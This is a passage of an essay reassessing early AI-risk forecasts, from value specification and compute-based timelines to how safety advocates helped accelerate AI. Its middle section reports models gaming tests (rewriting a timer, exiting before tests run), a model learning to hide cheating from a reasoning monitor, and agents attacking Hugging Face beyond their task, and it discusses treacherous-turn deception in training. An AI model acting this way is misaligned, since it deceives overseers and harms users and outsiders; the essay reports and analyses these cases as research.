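Another commenter objected that training can also penalise bad values. If half the training examples reward considerate behaviour, an inconsiderate model will do badly on them. Bensinger replied with an argument similar to Bostrom's treacherous turn. An AI that wants something unrelated, such as calculating digits of pi, might behave well in training because it believes this serves its goal, and it would earn the same rewards as an AI that really cared. That is possible in principle, but it assumes that the AI already has a lasting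 goal and understands its situation. The commenter thought that training would form a model's goals from the behaviour it rewards. Neither of them had direct evidence of what happens inside a model.

Another comment put the problem in terms of description length. Suppose that training tends to find simple goals, and that each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves the chance that the AI learns it. The following numbers are invented.

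| | Intended goal | Flawed substitute | How much likelier the substitute is |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with a crude picture of the world | 1,010 bits | 1,000 bits | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times |
| AI that already has human concepts | 30 bits | 20 bits | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times |

Once an AI has concepts such as "honest" and "safe", it takes far fewer bits to point to the intended goal. But the substitute goal also becomes easier to describe, so a model's grasp of human values helps only if it shrinks the difference between the two. The commenter thought a goal of pure prediction was substantially easier to point to than human values, but left open whether it was also easier to point to than the goal of an AI that only pretends to share its trainers' aims.

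### What the old texts support

The participants' publications from the time matter more than their recollections. Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, wrote a paper on value learning in 2016, and MIRI published a research agenda in 2017. *Value is Complex and Fragile* comes from an online book of about 2012 by Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI. He had also compiled the timeline of early warnings as lukeprog.

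| Text | On writing values down | On making a machine pursue them |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's essay on wishes, 2007 | Every short wish leaves out something important | "The only safe genie is a genie that shares all your judgment criteria" |
| Muehlhauser's chapter, about 2012 | "we don't know what values to give an AI" | An AI will do what people wished for and not what they wanted |
| Soares's paper, 2016 | "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task" | A machine that understands its designers "would not necessarily act as intended" |
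| MIRI's agenda, 2017 | Writing out people's intentions in full is "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks" | An AI able to work out the intended goals must also be built to pursue them |

Yudkowsky and his colleagues are right that they distinguished knowing from caring long before GPT-4. Bensinger published the essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care* in 2013. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that an AI might realise its makers had meant something else and carry on regardless, because its goal was not to do what they meant. The agenda makes the same point about people, who can know that sex evolved for reproduction and still use contraception.

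But the texts don't support the claim that getting a machine to care about human values was the only hard part. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this a "pretty realistic" depiction of AI, and the first difficulty he gave was that the broom's goal left out most of what Mickey cared about. He also said that most of the critical work was in designing a process for learning values and connecting it correctly to the part of the system that pursues them, which implies that both are hard. Bensinger later explained that the example was never about a machine misunderstanding English, but about how hard it is to describe even a small task as a ranking of possible worlds that a machine can safely maximize. That is a fair account of the example, but the difficulty it describes is still one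 of specification.

The best evidence for Barnett's view is a page on Arbital, MIRI's old reference site. It describes the ideal as a function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns its true value, and adds that for a superintelligence "this probably solves the whole problem". The author presumably meant the solution to include making the AI care about that value, but nobody who thought specifying it was trivial would have written that sentence.

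The ideal function on that page also sets a higher standard than GPT-4's answers meet. It returns people's "true intended notion of value", whereas GPT-4 answers roughly as an ordinary person would. Soares said in his replies that the hard part had always been picking out concepts that are safe to optimize very hard, rather than knowing to call an ambulance for a woman in labour. By that standard, GPT-4's answers settle little. However, the 2007 essay describes the target as all the judgements that "you would make", which is the ordinary person's standard.

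The 2009 claim that values are fragile is separate, and Barnett said his post did not address it. Testing it would require a system that optimizes a nearly correct version of human values far harder than any current system can.

### Models that know a rule and break it

If knowing and caring are separate, we should find systems that can state a rule and then break it. Since 2025 researchers have found many. Sydney Von Arx, Lawrence Chan and Elizabeth Barnes of METR reported several cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, a researcher asked OpenAI's o3 model to make a program run faster, and it rewrote the timer so that the program always looked fast. When the researchers asked models about such strategies, the models disavowed them, so they evidently knew that users wanted something else. o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of tasks, where it could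 see how the scoring worked, but in under 1% of its attempts at another.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks and rewarded it when its code passed the tests. The model found that it could end the program early, so that the tests never ran and it still got the reward. It often described this plan openly in its written reasoning. The researchers then had a second language model read the reasoning and penalised the first model whenever it mentioned cheating. With enough of this training, the first model kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

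In July 2026, many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had also written that the attack was outside their task. These cases support Yudkowsky's distinction, since better understanding did not by itself produce better conduct. But they support a milder claim than "the machine doesn't care", because models do what users ask most of the time. VojtaKovarik, commenting on Barnett's post, said that current models do care about people's preferences, and that the question was always whether much more powerful systems would care robustly.

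The same cases also show that specification is still difficult. The programmers wanted working code but rewarded passing tests, and the model learned to pass the tests without writing working code, just as the pump could get someone far from the building without making them safe. Barnett proposes having a language model fill such gaps by judging results. The OpenAI experiment partly tested that idea, and training with the judge taught the model to hide its reasoning. This was a single experiment in one setting, and the judge read the model's reasoning rather than rating outcomes in general, so a better judge might do better. But it is still difficult to describe what people want, now in a training reward instead of a wish.

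### Scoring a claim with two readings

The early writers warned that nobody could write human values down and that machines might not care about them. An admirer can count the cheating models as a success for the second warning, and a critic can count GPT-4 as a failure of the first. Neither side tests the forecast if it chooses which warning to judge after seeing the results.

A small calculation shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a theory gives each of two independent claims a 90% chance of coming true, and a rival gives each 50%. One claim then comes true and the other fails.

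| How people score it | Calculation | Likelihood ratio for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| They fixed on the successful claim in advance | 0.9 / 0.5 | 1.8 |
| They accept whichever claim comes true | 0.99 / 0.75 | 1.3 |
| They count both claims | (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.5) | 0.36 |

Counting the theory as successful if either claim comes true earns it less credit, because the rival theory also gives a three in four chance that at least one will. A vague claim is more likely to come true, so it is weaker evidence when it does. If the writers made both claims, the third line applies, and the same two events count against the theory. The real numbers are unknown, but the early writers can't get full credit for the warning about caring unless the claim about specification also counts against them.

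### How to fix a reading

A fair reading should start from what was published at the time. An author's later statements are weaker evidence, because people forget what they used to think. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to his 2007 essay saying that its example "is not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all". The Outcome Pump in that example is not an AI, but *Value is Complex and Fragile* had told readers to imagine advanced AI as such a pump, and one reviewer of Barnett's post thought it implausible that the story was not a parable about AI.

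Readers who wrote before the dispute began are useful witnesses because they had no stake in it. Muehlhauser wrote that a mind that didn't evolve with people "wouldn't know what not to do", which sounds like a claim about knowledge. He also wrote that an AI with a complete map of somebody's brain could in principle compute that person's judgements, so he did not think an AI could never have that knowledge. Rational Animations' *The hidden complexity of wishes* (2023), a film of the essay, came out eight days before Barnett's post. Its summary mentions both that values are hard to specify and that nobody knows how to make AIs follow them. Readers close to the early writers seem to have heard both claims, often together.

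The work people chose to do is harder to reinterpret. Bensinger pointed out that MIRI worked on making advanced AI understandable and possible to aim, rather than on language or machine ethics. Somebody who thought moral judgement was the bottleneck would have done the opposite. This is good evidence that getting a machine to care about human values mattered more to them than getting it to understand those values. But Soares's paper and the Arbital page show that they also worked on specification, so their choice of work supports giving the two claims unequal weight, not dropping one.

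Bensinger admitted that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well before it could match people at science in general. In 2010 Yudkowsky had welcomed a commenter's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Another reader argued that this was a forecast about timing, and that it meant superintelligence would arrive within a few decades of machines that understand English. On that reading, it may still come true. Even so, the remark leaves little room for a period of years in which people can use a machine's grasp of ordinary morality to train its successors, and that period is now under way.

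Soares recalled predicting in late 2021 or early 2022 that language models would find ethical questions no harder than any others. This would be valuable evidence if he had published it, though GPT-3 had already made it an easier prediction. In 2023 he publicly described a harder test, which was to train a model only on material up to 1990 and ask it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect the next generation of models to come up with the indirect schemes his colleagues devised after 1990, in which the AI works out what people would want on reflection. He warned that the test was only loosely connected to the ability he cared about, but anyone can score it without asking him what he meant.

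## Forecasters who reasoned from computing power

How much credit a forecaster deserves depends partly on what other people believed at the time. Yudkowsky expected a small team with a few insights to write the first powerful AI, and he didn't change his mind when Hanson told him in 2008 that building one would take a lot of computing power. Others had been forecasting AI from the growth of computing power since the 1970s, and their account of how it would arrive has held up better than Yudkowsky's seed AI scenario.

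### How much computing a brain does

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, first estimated the brain's computing power by comparing its switching operations with those in computer circuits. He recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he got about a trillion operations per second and wrote this up in 1974. AI researchers' computers had run at about a million operations per second for 20 years, so people thought his estimate was horribly pessimistic.

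He later found a better starting point in the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. As Moravec explained in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the retina detects edges and movement at a million points about ten times a second. A robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second

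The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain would take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec predicted when AI would reach human level by extending the trend in computer speeds until it matched the brain's. In 1988 he put the brain at 10¹³ calculations per second and expected human-level AI around 2010, when supercomputers would be fast enough. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) predicted that cheap machines would be powerful enough in the 2020s, and argued that AI programs tended to improve as fast as researchers got faster hardware. But in *Rise of the Robots* he expected robots to start rivalling human intelligence only by 2050, so he no longer assumed that intelligence would follow as soon as the hardware existed.

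The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar calculation with a much higher figure for the brain. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he predicted that in 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test by being indistinguishable from a person in conversation. He still gave that date in the *Ray Kurzweil* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast.

| Forecast | Brain's operations per second | When computers would match it | Human-level machines |
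|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | Supercomputers, about 2010 | About 2010 |
| Moravec, late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | Cheap machines, 2020s | By 2050 |
| Kurzweil, about 2000 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | A $1,000 computer, 2023 | 2029 |

A large error in estimating the brain's computing power shifts this kind of forecast relatively little. Kurzweil's estimate is 200 times Moravec's later one, but if computing power doubles every 18 months, computers make up that difference in less than 12 years. The forecast can be much further off if hardware isn't what holds AI back. By the end of 2009, a desktop computer with two good graphics cards could do about 10¹³ operations per second, Moravec's 1988 estimate for the whole brain, but no desktop computer had human-level intelligence. Either the brain does more than Moravec thought, or fast hardware is not enough without the right algorithms and a great deal of training.

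### Legg's forecast

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, read Kurzweil's book in about 2001. In Patel's 2023 interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg says the book convinced him that computing power and the world's data would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that algorithms able to use more of both would become increasingly valuable, giving people a strong incentive to find them. Better algorithms would then make chips and data worth more and attract more investment. Legg also worked out that by the 2020s developers could train a system on much more data than a person takes in over a lifetime, and he expected major advances to start then.

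This account is better than Moravec's because it gives a reason why the algorithms would arrive as well as the hardware. Legg gave it in hindsight, but he also published forecasts at the time. In a 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he wrote that computing power was no longer likely to be the obstacle and that the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms. He guessed that within ten years deep belief networks, an early kind of many-layered neural network, and related methods would be able to do the job of the brain's cortex. His most likely year for roughly human-level AI was 2025, the mean of his forecast was 2028, and he was 90% sure it would come between 2018 and 2036.

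Carl Shulman, commenting on the post, asked how Legg could be 90% sure when people with similar knowledge would disagree. Legg answered that few people followed both neuroscience and the growth of computing power, and that the few he had asked gave similar dates, though he admitted they were probably not a fair sample. Shulman then named an expert in both AI and neuroscience who strongly disagreed, and Legg replied that he hoped the expert was right.

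Legg got some details wrong. Companies built today's language models with transformers instead of deep belief networks, and they did so without first working out how the brain learns, which he had expected to help a lot. The year he thought most likely for human-level AI passed without general agreement that it had arrived. According to Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg*, in December 2025 he still expected a "minimal" version in about two years, meaning an AI that no longer fails at mental tasks in ways that would surprise us in a person.

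Legg also thought human-level AI would be dangerous. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes a talk he gave in London on October 31, 2009. He expected that by the early 2020s many groups would be working on brain-like AI, and that those with promising results would get access to the largest supercomputers. He thought nobody would have a practical theory of "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for AI that is reliably safe for people, by then.

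TIME mentions a 2011 interview on LessWrong in which Legg gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. He also called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He put the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and thought nobody had a good estimate. He expected that the builders of such a system would probably scale it well beyond human ability themselves, and that it would be likely to improve itself only after that. He also worried that once mainstream researchers took the danger seriously, companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race. Legg shared Yudkowsky's priority, but his account of how AI would develop was much closer to what happened.

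### The computation needed to train a mind

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated how much computing power it takes to run a mind. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the large charitable funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it takes to train one. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of that year, had taken about 10²³ operations to train. A machine running at Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 32 years to do that many, and one running at Kurzweil's figure would need about two months. If Moravec was right about the brain, GPT-3's training had used as much computation as a person's brain does by the age of 32, yet GPT-3 was still far from human ability.

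Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains her method. She made several guesses at the computation needed to train "transformative" AI, each based on a comparison with biology, and gave more weight to the more plausible ones. Some were based on the human brain and differed in how far ahead the AI would have to plan. The strangest added up the computation in the brains of every animal in evolutionary history, and treated all animals except tiny worms called nematodes as negligible.

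She then projected how much computation developers would have. Here she used *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. In simplified form,

growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in operations per dollar × growth in algorithmic efficiency

AI becomes possible once there is enough effective compute. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra's report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

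### "The trick that never works"

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, called this kind of forecast "the trick that never works". Through partly invented conversations, he argued that the date depends on three things: how much computing power will be available, how much people will know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of that knowledge. Moravec had a graph of available computing power but almost no information about the other two.

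Yudkowsky compared computation to electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. An AI uses electricity very differently from a brain, and he thought it would use computation just as differently. He was open about his own forecasting record, including his 1999 predictions that a seed AI would take off in 2020 and that a nanotechnology war would come before 2015.

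He also thought Cotra's date was too late, because if existing methods were not going to succeed until the 2050s, people would probably find better ones first. He gave few dates of his own, but he had offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously.

### What happened to Cotra's date

Cotra projected that effective compute would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but from 2020 to 2025 it grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year. She was close on spending and chip prices. Her biggest error was on algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to grow about 30% a year but which grew about 200% a year.

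The next table shows why this mattered so much. It assumes steady growth and leaves out most of her calculation, which gave later dates.

| How much more effective compute AI needs | Years at 3.6 times a year | Years at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ times | 18 | 10 |
| 10¹² times | 22 | 12 |
| 10¹⁴ times | 25 | 14 |

Multiplying the requirement by 100 adds two to four years, while the faster growth removes eight to eleven. Critics put a lot of effort into the nematodes and the brain, but the growth rate mattered much more.

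Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on algorithms. She relied mainly on one paper, which found that between 2012 and 2019 researchers cut the computation needed to match the image-recognition network AlexNet by a factor of 44, halving it about every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't aim directly at a target nobody has reached. Later work found that progress looks much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like AlexNet's, where people have already made most of the possible improvements.

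In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her reasons included surprisingly fast progress and a lower bar for what counts as transformative. In 2025 John Crox put the observed growth rates into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, and it gave 2030.

Yudkowsky identified the weak point, because ignorance about algorithms did throw off Cotra's date. But he thought the whole approach was nearly useless, whereas with corrected growth rates it gives a date that many forecasters now find plausible. He was right that Cotra's date was too late, but not because a better method replaced neural networks. If transformative AI arrives by 2031, a forecaster who gave that a 50% chance in 2020 will have a likelihood ratio of 5 over Cotra, who gave it 10%. That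 is a considerable advantage, but smaller than the gap between medians of 2030 and 2052 suggests.

The corrected date of 2030 matches only current forecasts, many of which extend the same trends, so the agreement is weak evidence that the model is right. Forecasts also change when nothing in the world has. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its date for AI that fully automates programming three to five years later, mainly because it revised its model of how much AI speeds up research. In August 2026 the group reported that its dates had become slightly earlier again. Astral Codex Ten put most current forecasts of human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, with later dates coming mainly from people who expect the present approach to fail.

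### Why so many people missed it

Before GPT-3, few people thought making neural networks much larger would be enough for rapid progress. Gwern Branwen saw GPT-3 in 2020 as the decisive public evidence for the view he associates with Moravec, Legg and Kurzweil. He thinks he saw this sooner than Yudkowsky because he followed neural network research more closely and collected examples of larger networks doing better.

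In *On being wrong about AI* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains his mistake in telling Yudkowsky in 2009 that superhuman AI might be thousands of years away. In his defence, he points out that Yudkowsky had expected somebody to discover a revolutionary key to AI, which didn't happen. Kurzweil had foreseen more of what did happen, but Aaronson couldn't believe that a sound method would give dates as precise as 2045 for the "singularity", a point at which computers transform human life.

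Aaronson's most telling example is from 2014, when he thought somebody should be able to build a far better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet. He wondered why the experts weren't trying this and assumed they had a good reason. Two researchers responded in the comments on his post. Misha Belkin recalled that in 2010 he and others thought they understood the theory of machine learning fairly well, and that it seemed to rule out such progress. Peter Norvig had long thought Kurzweil was too fond of exponential curves, but he admitted that Kurzweil's predictions had been better than his own.

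A reader told Aaronson, "You were wrong for the right reasons. Eliezer was right for the wrong reasons." Aaronson was harder on himself. He had been right that no trend reliably showed when human-level AI would arrive, but he had demanded evidence only from people who predicted dramatic change, not from those who expected things to stay much the same. Someone who had no idea when AI would arrive should have taken more seriously the possibility that it would come soon.

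### Did a better model lead to the same worry?

The early AI-risk thinkers had a better model available in Kurzweil's book, which came out two years before *Creating Friendly AI*. At a talk in about 2004, Yudkowsky asked Kurzweil why computing power should keep growing at the same rate once machines could think thousands of times faster than people and improve the chips themselves. It was a good question, but it was about what would happen after human-level AI, and Kurzweil's trend was more useful for the years before it.

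In 2001 it was reasonable to doubt that trend, since faster hardware had not produced anything close to general intelligence. It was harder to dismiss by 2009, when Legg reported that graphics cards could train large deep belief networks about 100 times faster than ordinary processors. Even then the evidence did not show that large networks would be enough, but a writer preparing for several possibilities could have given this one much more attention than Yudkowsky did.

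Most people who had the better model did not make AI risk their priority. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec presented intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. Kurzweil has mostly treated the singularity as good news. Legg recalls that DeepMind's first safety hire, in about 2013, would only work on safety part-time because he feared that giving up his other research would harm his career.

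Forecasters can use trends in computing power to estimate when powerful AI will arrive, but not whether people will be able to control it. Legg addressed control with a separate claim, that a theory of safe AI would not be ready in time. Yudkowsky had been arguing for such a theory since 2001, and on this point he was ahead of Moravec and Kurzweil. But Legg also saw a difficulty in developing the theory so early. He said in 2011 that any abstract analysis of the safety of human-level AI would be "very shaky" until people had a concrete understanding of how it would work.

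## Acting on the conclusion: the turn to AI risk around 2015 and its effects

People acted on the worry about AI risk despite Legg's doubts about early safety theory. From about 2015, a growing number chose careers and donated money on the assumption that AI would matter more than almost anything else. Many belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. People still disagree about whether these choices made AI safer, which is a separate question from whether the people who made them were right about AI's importance.

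### A critic changes his mind

In the summer of 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews went to an effective altruism conference at Google's offices in Mountain View, California. He knew effective altruists mainly as people who paid for malaria nets and campaigned against cages for hens, but most of those he met wanted to talk about AI. His Vox article, *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), describes a movement that was mostly white, mostly male and full of tech workers. He thought the computer scientists had persuaded one another that the best way to save the world was to do computer science. Several people told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison.

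*My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (Ball 2021) reprints a passage in which Matthews also attacked their argument. People at the conference admitted that their chance of reducing the danger might be tiny. But 10⁵² people might live in the future, so they thought that even a tiny improvement in the odds would do more good than any work on poverty. Matthews replied that this logic could defend almost anything, and the arithmetic supports him. A project that lowers the probability of extinction by 10⁻⁴⁰ would save a trillion lives on average (10⁵² × 10⁻⁴⁰ = 10¹²), and nobody can tell a probability that small from zero.

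Effective altruists disagreed about how seriously to take Matthews. In *Effective altruism is a big tent*, several of them called his article well worth reading and answered its criticisms politely. *A response to Matthews on AI risk* was sharper and argued that factual mistakes undermined major parts of his case.

In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) calls it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong eleven years earlier. He credits the people he met with being open to the possibility that AI would become hugely important, improve quickly and transform society, and that helping people adapt to it was among the most valuable things anybody could do. He does not credit them with the right estimate of the danger. They disagreed about that in 2015 and still do, so he does not think his mistake was failing to adopt any particular person's view.

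He says he was misled partly by assuming that if the danger were real, computer scientists would be issuing joint statements and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He now thinks such institutions are worse at prediction than he believed, or less interested in it. His dislike of anything resembling futurism also misled him. He still thinks long chains of speculation are unreliable, but says they worked "shockingly well" this time.

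The argument from 10⁵² future people is still bad despite the reversal. Matthews's objection to it was good, but he drew the wrong conclusion, since AI could still deserve attention for better reasons.

Matthews's evidence for the movement's foresight is weaker than it looks. He names three people from the conference who went on to do important work. Chris Olah more or less founded mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and co-founded Anthropic. Amanda Askell shaped the personality of Anthropic's Claude models, and Buck Shlegeris founded Redwood Research. But Matthews admits that he doesn't remember everybody he met, and people tend to remember the ones who became well known. Askell and Shlegeris had also not yet started working full-time on AI safety at the time. Matthews has no obvious reason to exaggerate his own mistake, but he is no longer an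 outsider, because he now works for Open Philanthropy (since renamed), which funds work on AI risk.

His most important decision was to trust this community "much, much more", a rule he calls blunt. In practice, the trust is limited. In 2015 he would have dismissed outright a prediction that AI will make the economy grow by 30% a year, and he is still extremely sceptical of such predictions. He promises to listen to strange forecasts but not to believe them, which is much less than deference.

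### What would have happened anyway

Some readers of the essay accepted that the community had been right about AI's progress but doubted that its work had helped. One pointed out that *2001: A Space Odyssey* came out in 1968, *The Terminator* in 1984 and *The Matrix* in 1999. On this view, the public was already familiar with the idea of dangerous machines, and recent progress would have alarmed world leaders without AI safety campaigners.

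The films certainly spread the idea of a hostile machine, but the early writers warned about an indifferent one. Among experts, the films may even have made the warning harder to take seriously. A former student of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, recalls that Bengio at first put the concerns down to people reading too much science fiction. After *Superintelligence* came out, researchers who had ignored the subject felt they had to defend themselves in public, which meant discussing it. Bengio later became a leading advocate of reducing the risk, although AI's progress may have persuaded him more than any book did.

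The same reader thought companies would have done much of the safety work anyway, because customers don't want an unreliable product that nobody understands. That is convincing for faults that customers notice, but less so for faults that harm outsiders or appear only in rare circumstances. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to keep its agents out of Hugging Face, and its precautions still failed, though two decades of warnings had not produced adequate precautions either.

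Nobody has shown that the work lowered the risk. Defenders point to government institutes that test AI, independent testers such as METR, and programmes that train new safety researchers. These achievements are real, but they are only steps towards lower risk, and nobody has measured their effect on it. One defender replied that AI had not yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one. This explains why proof is missing.

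The money and talent could also have gone to other causes, such as malaria nets. A net lasts about three years, but most of its estimated benefit comes from the decades of life ahead of the child it saves. An AI catastrophe would wipe out much of that benefit, so people who think catastrophe likely have a reason to value nets less, though nets keep nearly all their value for those who think it unlikely. The turn to AI may also pay for more nets. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which one estimate puts at about $37.8 billion, and some of that could go to global health, though the money would come from selling the kind of technology that worried many of the donors in the first place.

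### The introduction that led to DeepMind

A harsher criticism is that the people who warned about AI helped to build it. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj compares them to scientists who rightly thought viruses were dangerous and then did risky experiments on them that, according to one disputed theory, caused the COVID-19 pandemic.

The first case is DeepMind. *Book Review*, a post on the blog Millicosm about Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, describes how Yudkowsky helped it find its first investor. Shane Legg took his co-founder Demis Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised, and introduced him to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky then introduced them to the investor Peter Thiel. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Mallaby dates the meeting to 2010 and puts Thiel's investment at about $2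 million. Business Insider, citing the New York Times, gives $2.25 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also supports AI safety research, invested in later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

We can only guess what would have happened without the introduction. Mallaby says that Hassabis had "no plan B", because no other investor was crazy enough to back an AI company whose first product was more than a decade away. If so, Thiel's money was very hard to replace. Yudkowsky's introduction was probably easier to replace. Business Insider quotes Hassabis as saying that he had prepared for the meeting with Thiel for a year, and somebody that determined would probably have found another way to reach him.

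The boom in neural networks would probably have happened without DeepMind, since AlexNet came from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto. Yudkowsky's introduction may have affected who led the research and perhaps how soon some results arrived, but modern AI is unlikely to have depended on it.

### How one careful project became a race

Hassabis was outside the crowd around the Singularity Summit but shared its belief that a single project offered the best chance of safe AI. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's history, he imagined gathering the best scientists in a secluded research centre, rather like the Manhattan Project. When he sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, he bargained for a committee to oversee the technology and invited Elon Musk to join. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans at a meeting. In Mallaby's account, they then used what they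 had heard to double-cross Hassabis by supporting a rival company, OpenAI.

Fear of AI was one reason for founding OpenAI. Earlier in 2015, AI developers such as Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever, later OpenAI's chief scientist, had attended a gathering with Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Soares and Musk, which the podcast episode *The Scouts* describes. Musk said he feared leaving AI to a large corporation, and he was angry that Google's co-founder Larry Page thought it "speciesist" to worry about machines replacing people. But Musk had also tried to buy DeepMind and lost to Google. Mallaby thinks he wanted to be the dominant industrialist of the century, which could have been reason enough to start an AI company. He might therefore have entered AI even if nobody had warned him about it.

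Anthropic's founders had a closer connection to the warnings. Dario Amodei and others left OpenAI and founded the company in 2021 as a safety-focused laboratory. According to henryaj, Anthropic was already testing a first version of Claude privately when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. The LessWrong *Book review* reports Mallaby's finding that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release its own chatbot. If he is right, Anthropic's unreleased chatbot helped start the commercial race, even though the company was founded for safety.

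Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. The reviewer disagrees, because much of the evidence in Mallaby's book points to the personal motives of Musk and Altman, and because hostile countries have agreed on limits to nuclear weapons. But competition was far from the only motive for building AI. When Bostrom asked Hinton why he did the research if he expected governments to use it to terrorise people, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Curious scientists would have kept going without competition, though perhaps with less money.

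The idea of a sudden leap by one project gave careful people a reason to join the race. If the first project to build powerful AI will control what happens next, the most careful group should try to be first. To use invented numbers, suppose the chance of disaster is 20% if a careless company wins and 10% if a careful one does. If the careful company enters and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 20% to 15%. But if competition leaves both companies less time for testing and raises each risk by half, to 30% and 15%, the overall risk becomes 22.5%, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out.

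By 2026 several developers were close to the lead. So far, being first has not brought the control that would have justified the hurry, but the hurry has added to competition. A defender can answer that a careful company close to the lead can study the strongest models and press its rivals to take precautions. That may be a good reason to run such a company, but it's different from the argument for being first.

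henryaj compares the AI companies to the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Szilard first kept his findings quiet and urged colleagues to do the same. He pressed the United States to build a bomb only when he came to believe that Germany was building one. henryaj thinks AI developers skipped the first stage. The comparison is even closer than that, because Germany never came near to having a bomb, so Szilard's fear of a rival was also partly mistaken. Hassabis liked to tell visitors that Szilard had the idea at a pedestrian crossing near DeepMind's first office.

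### Human feedback and larger models

People who had warned about AI risk also contributed directly to the technology. In 2017, Christiano, Amodei, Legg and three colleagues published a way to train a machine when nobody can write down exactly what it should do. A person watches two short clips of the machine's behaviour and chooses the better one. From many such choices, a second neural network learns to predict which behaviour people prefer, and the machine then trains to score well with that network. For a language model, people compare written replies instead of clips. The technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

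The technique was meant to solve part of the old problem of giving a machine human values. But it also helped turn programs that merely continued text into assistants that people would pay for, and henryaj calls it essential to building the dangerous thing. Nobody disputes who wrote the paper or that companies adopted the method, but it is less clear how much the method sped up AI. Other researchers had already tried learning from human choices. Companies also had a strong reason to make their models useful, and could have trained chatbots on written examples of good replies instead.

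The push for larger models may have mattered more. Members of the same circles were among the first to find *scaling laws*, which describe how a language model's errors shrink predictably as developers increase its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. With these laws, a company could estimate what a much larger model would achieve before paying for it. The journalist Karen Hao, whom henryaj quotes, describes how Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 Nvidia chips in a supercomputer that Microsoft was about to deliver to OpenAI for one language model. He insisted on this even though many of his colleagues doubted that it would work and some wanted to increase the size more gradually.

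Other companies were slower to see the value of scale. The LessWrong *Book review* says that DeepMind underestimated scaling laws around 2019 and fell behind for a while. This makes it harder to argue that somebody else would have done the same at the same time.

For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose OpenAI had used a tenth as much computing power and the field had caught up only at its usual pace. Closing the tenfold gap would have taken about a year at the actual growth in effective compute, 10.7 times a year, or 1.8 years at Cotra's projected 3.6 times. The slower figure is probably fairer, because the success of large models itself attracted much of the later spending. The delay could have been much longer if nobody else had been willing to try. By Legg's old argument, it could also have been shorter, because cheap computing power gives many people a reason to look for methods that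 use it.

If Amodei's insistence brought powerful AI forward by a year or two, that was a large effect for one person, though far from causing AI to exist, and safety researchers lost time they might have used. The blame depends on what people could have known, as it does for the London reformers who flushed sewage into the Thames. In 2010 few people could have guessed that $2 million for a small company would matter so much. By 2020 Amodei had measurements suggesting that the larger model would work, and according to Hao he thought scaling language models was the fastest way to human-level AI.

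### Research for a machine that nobody built

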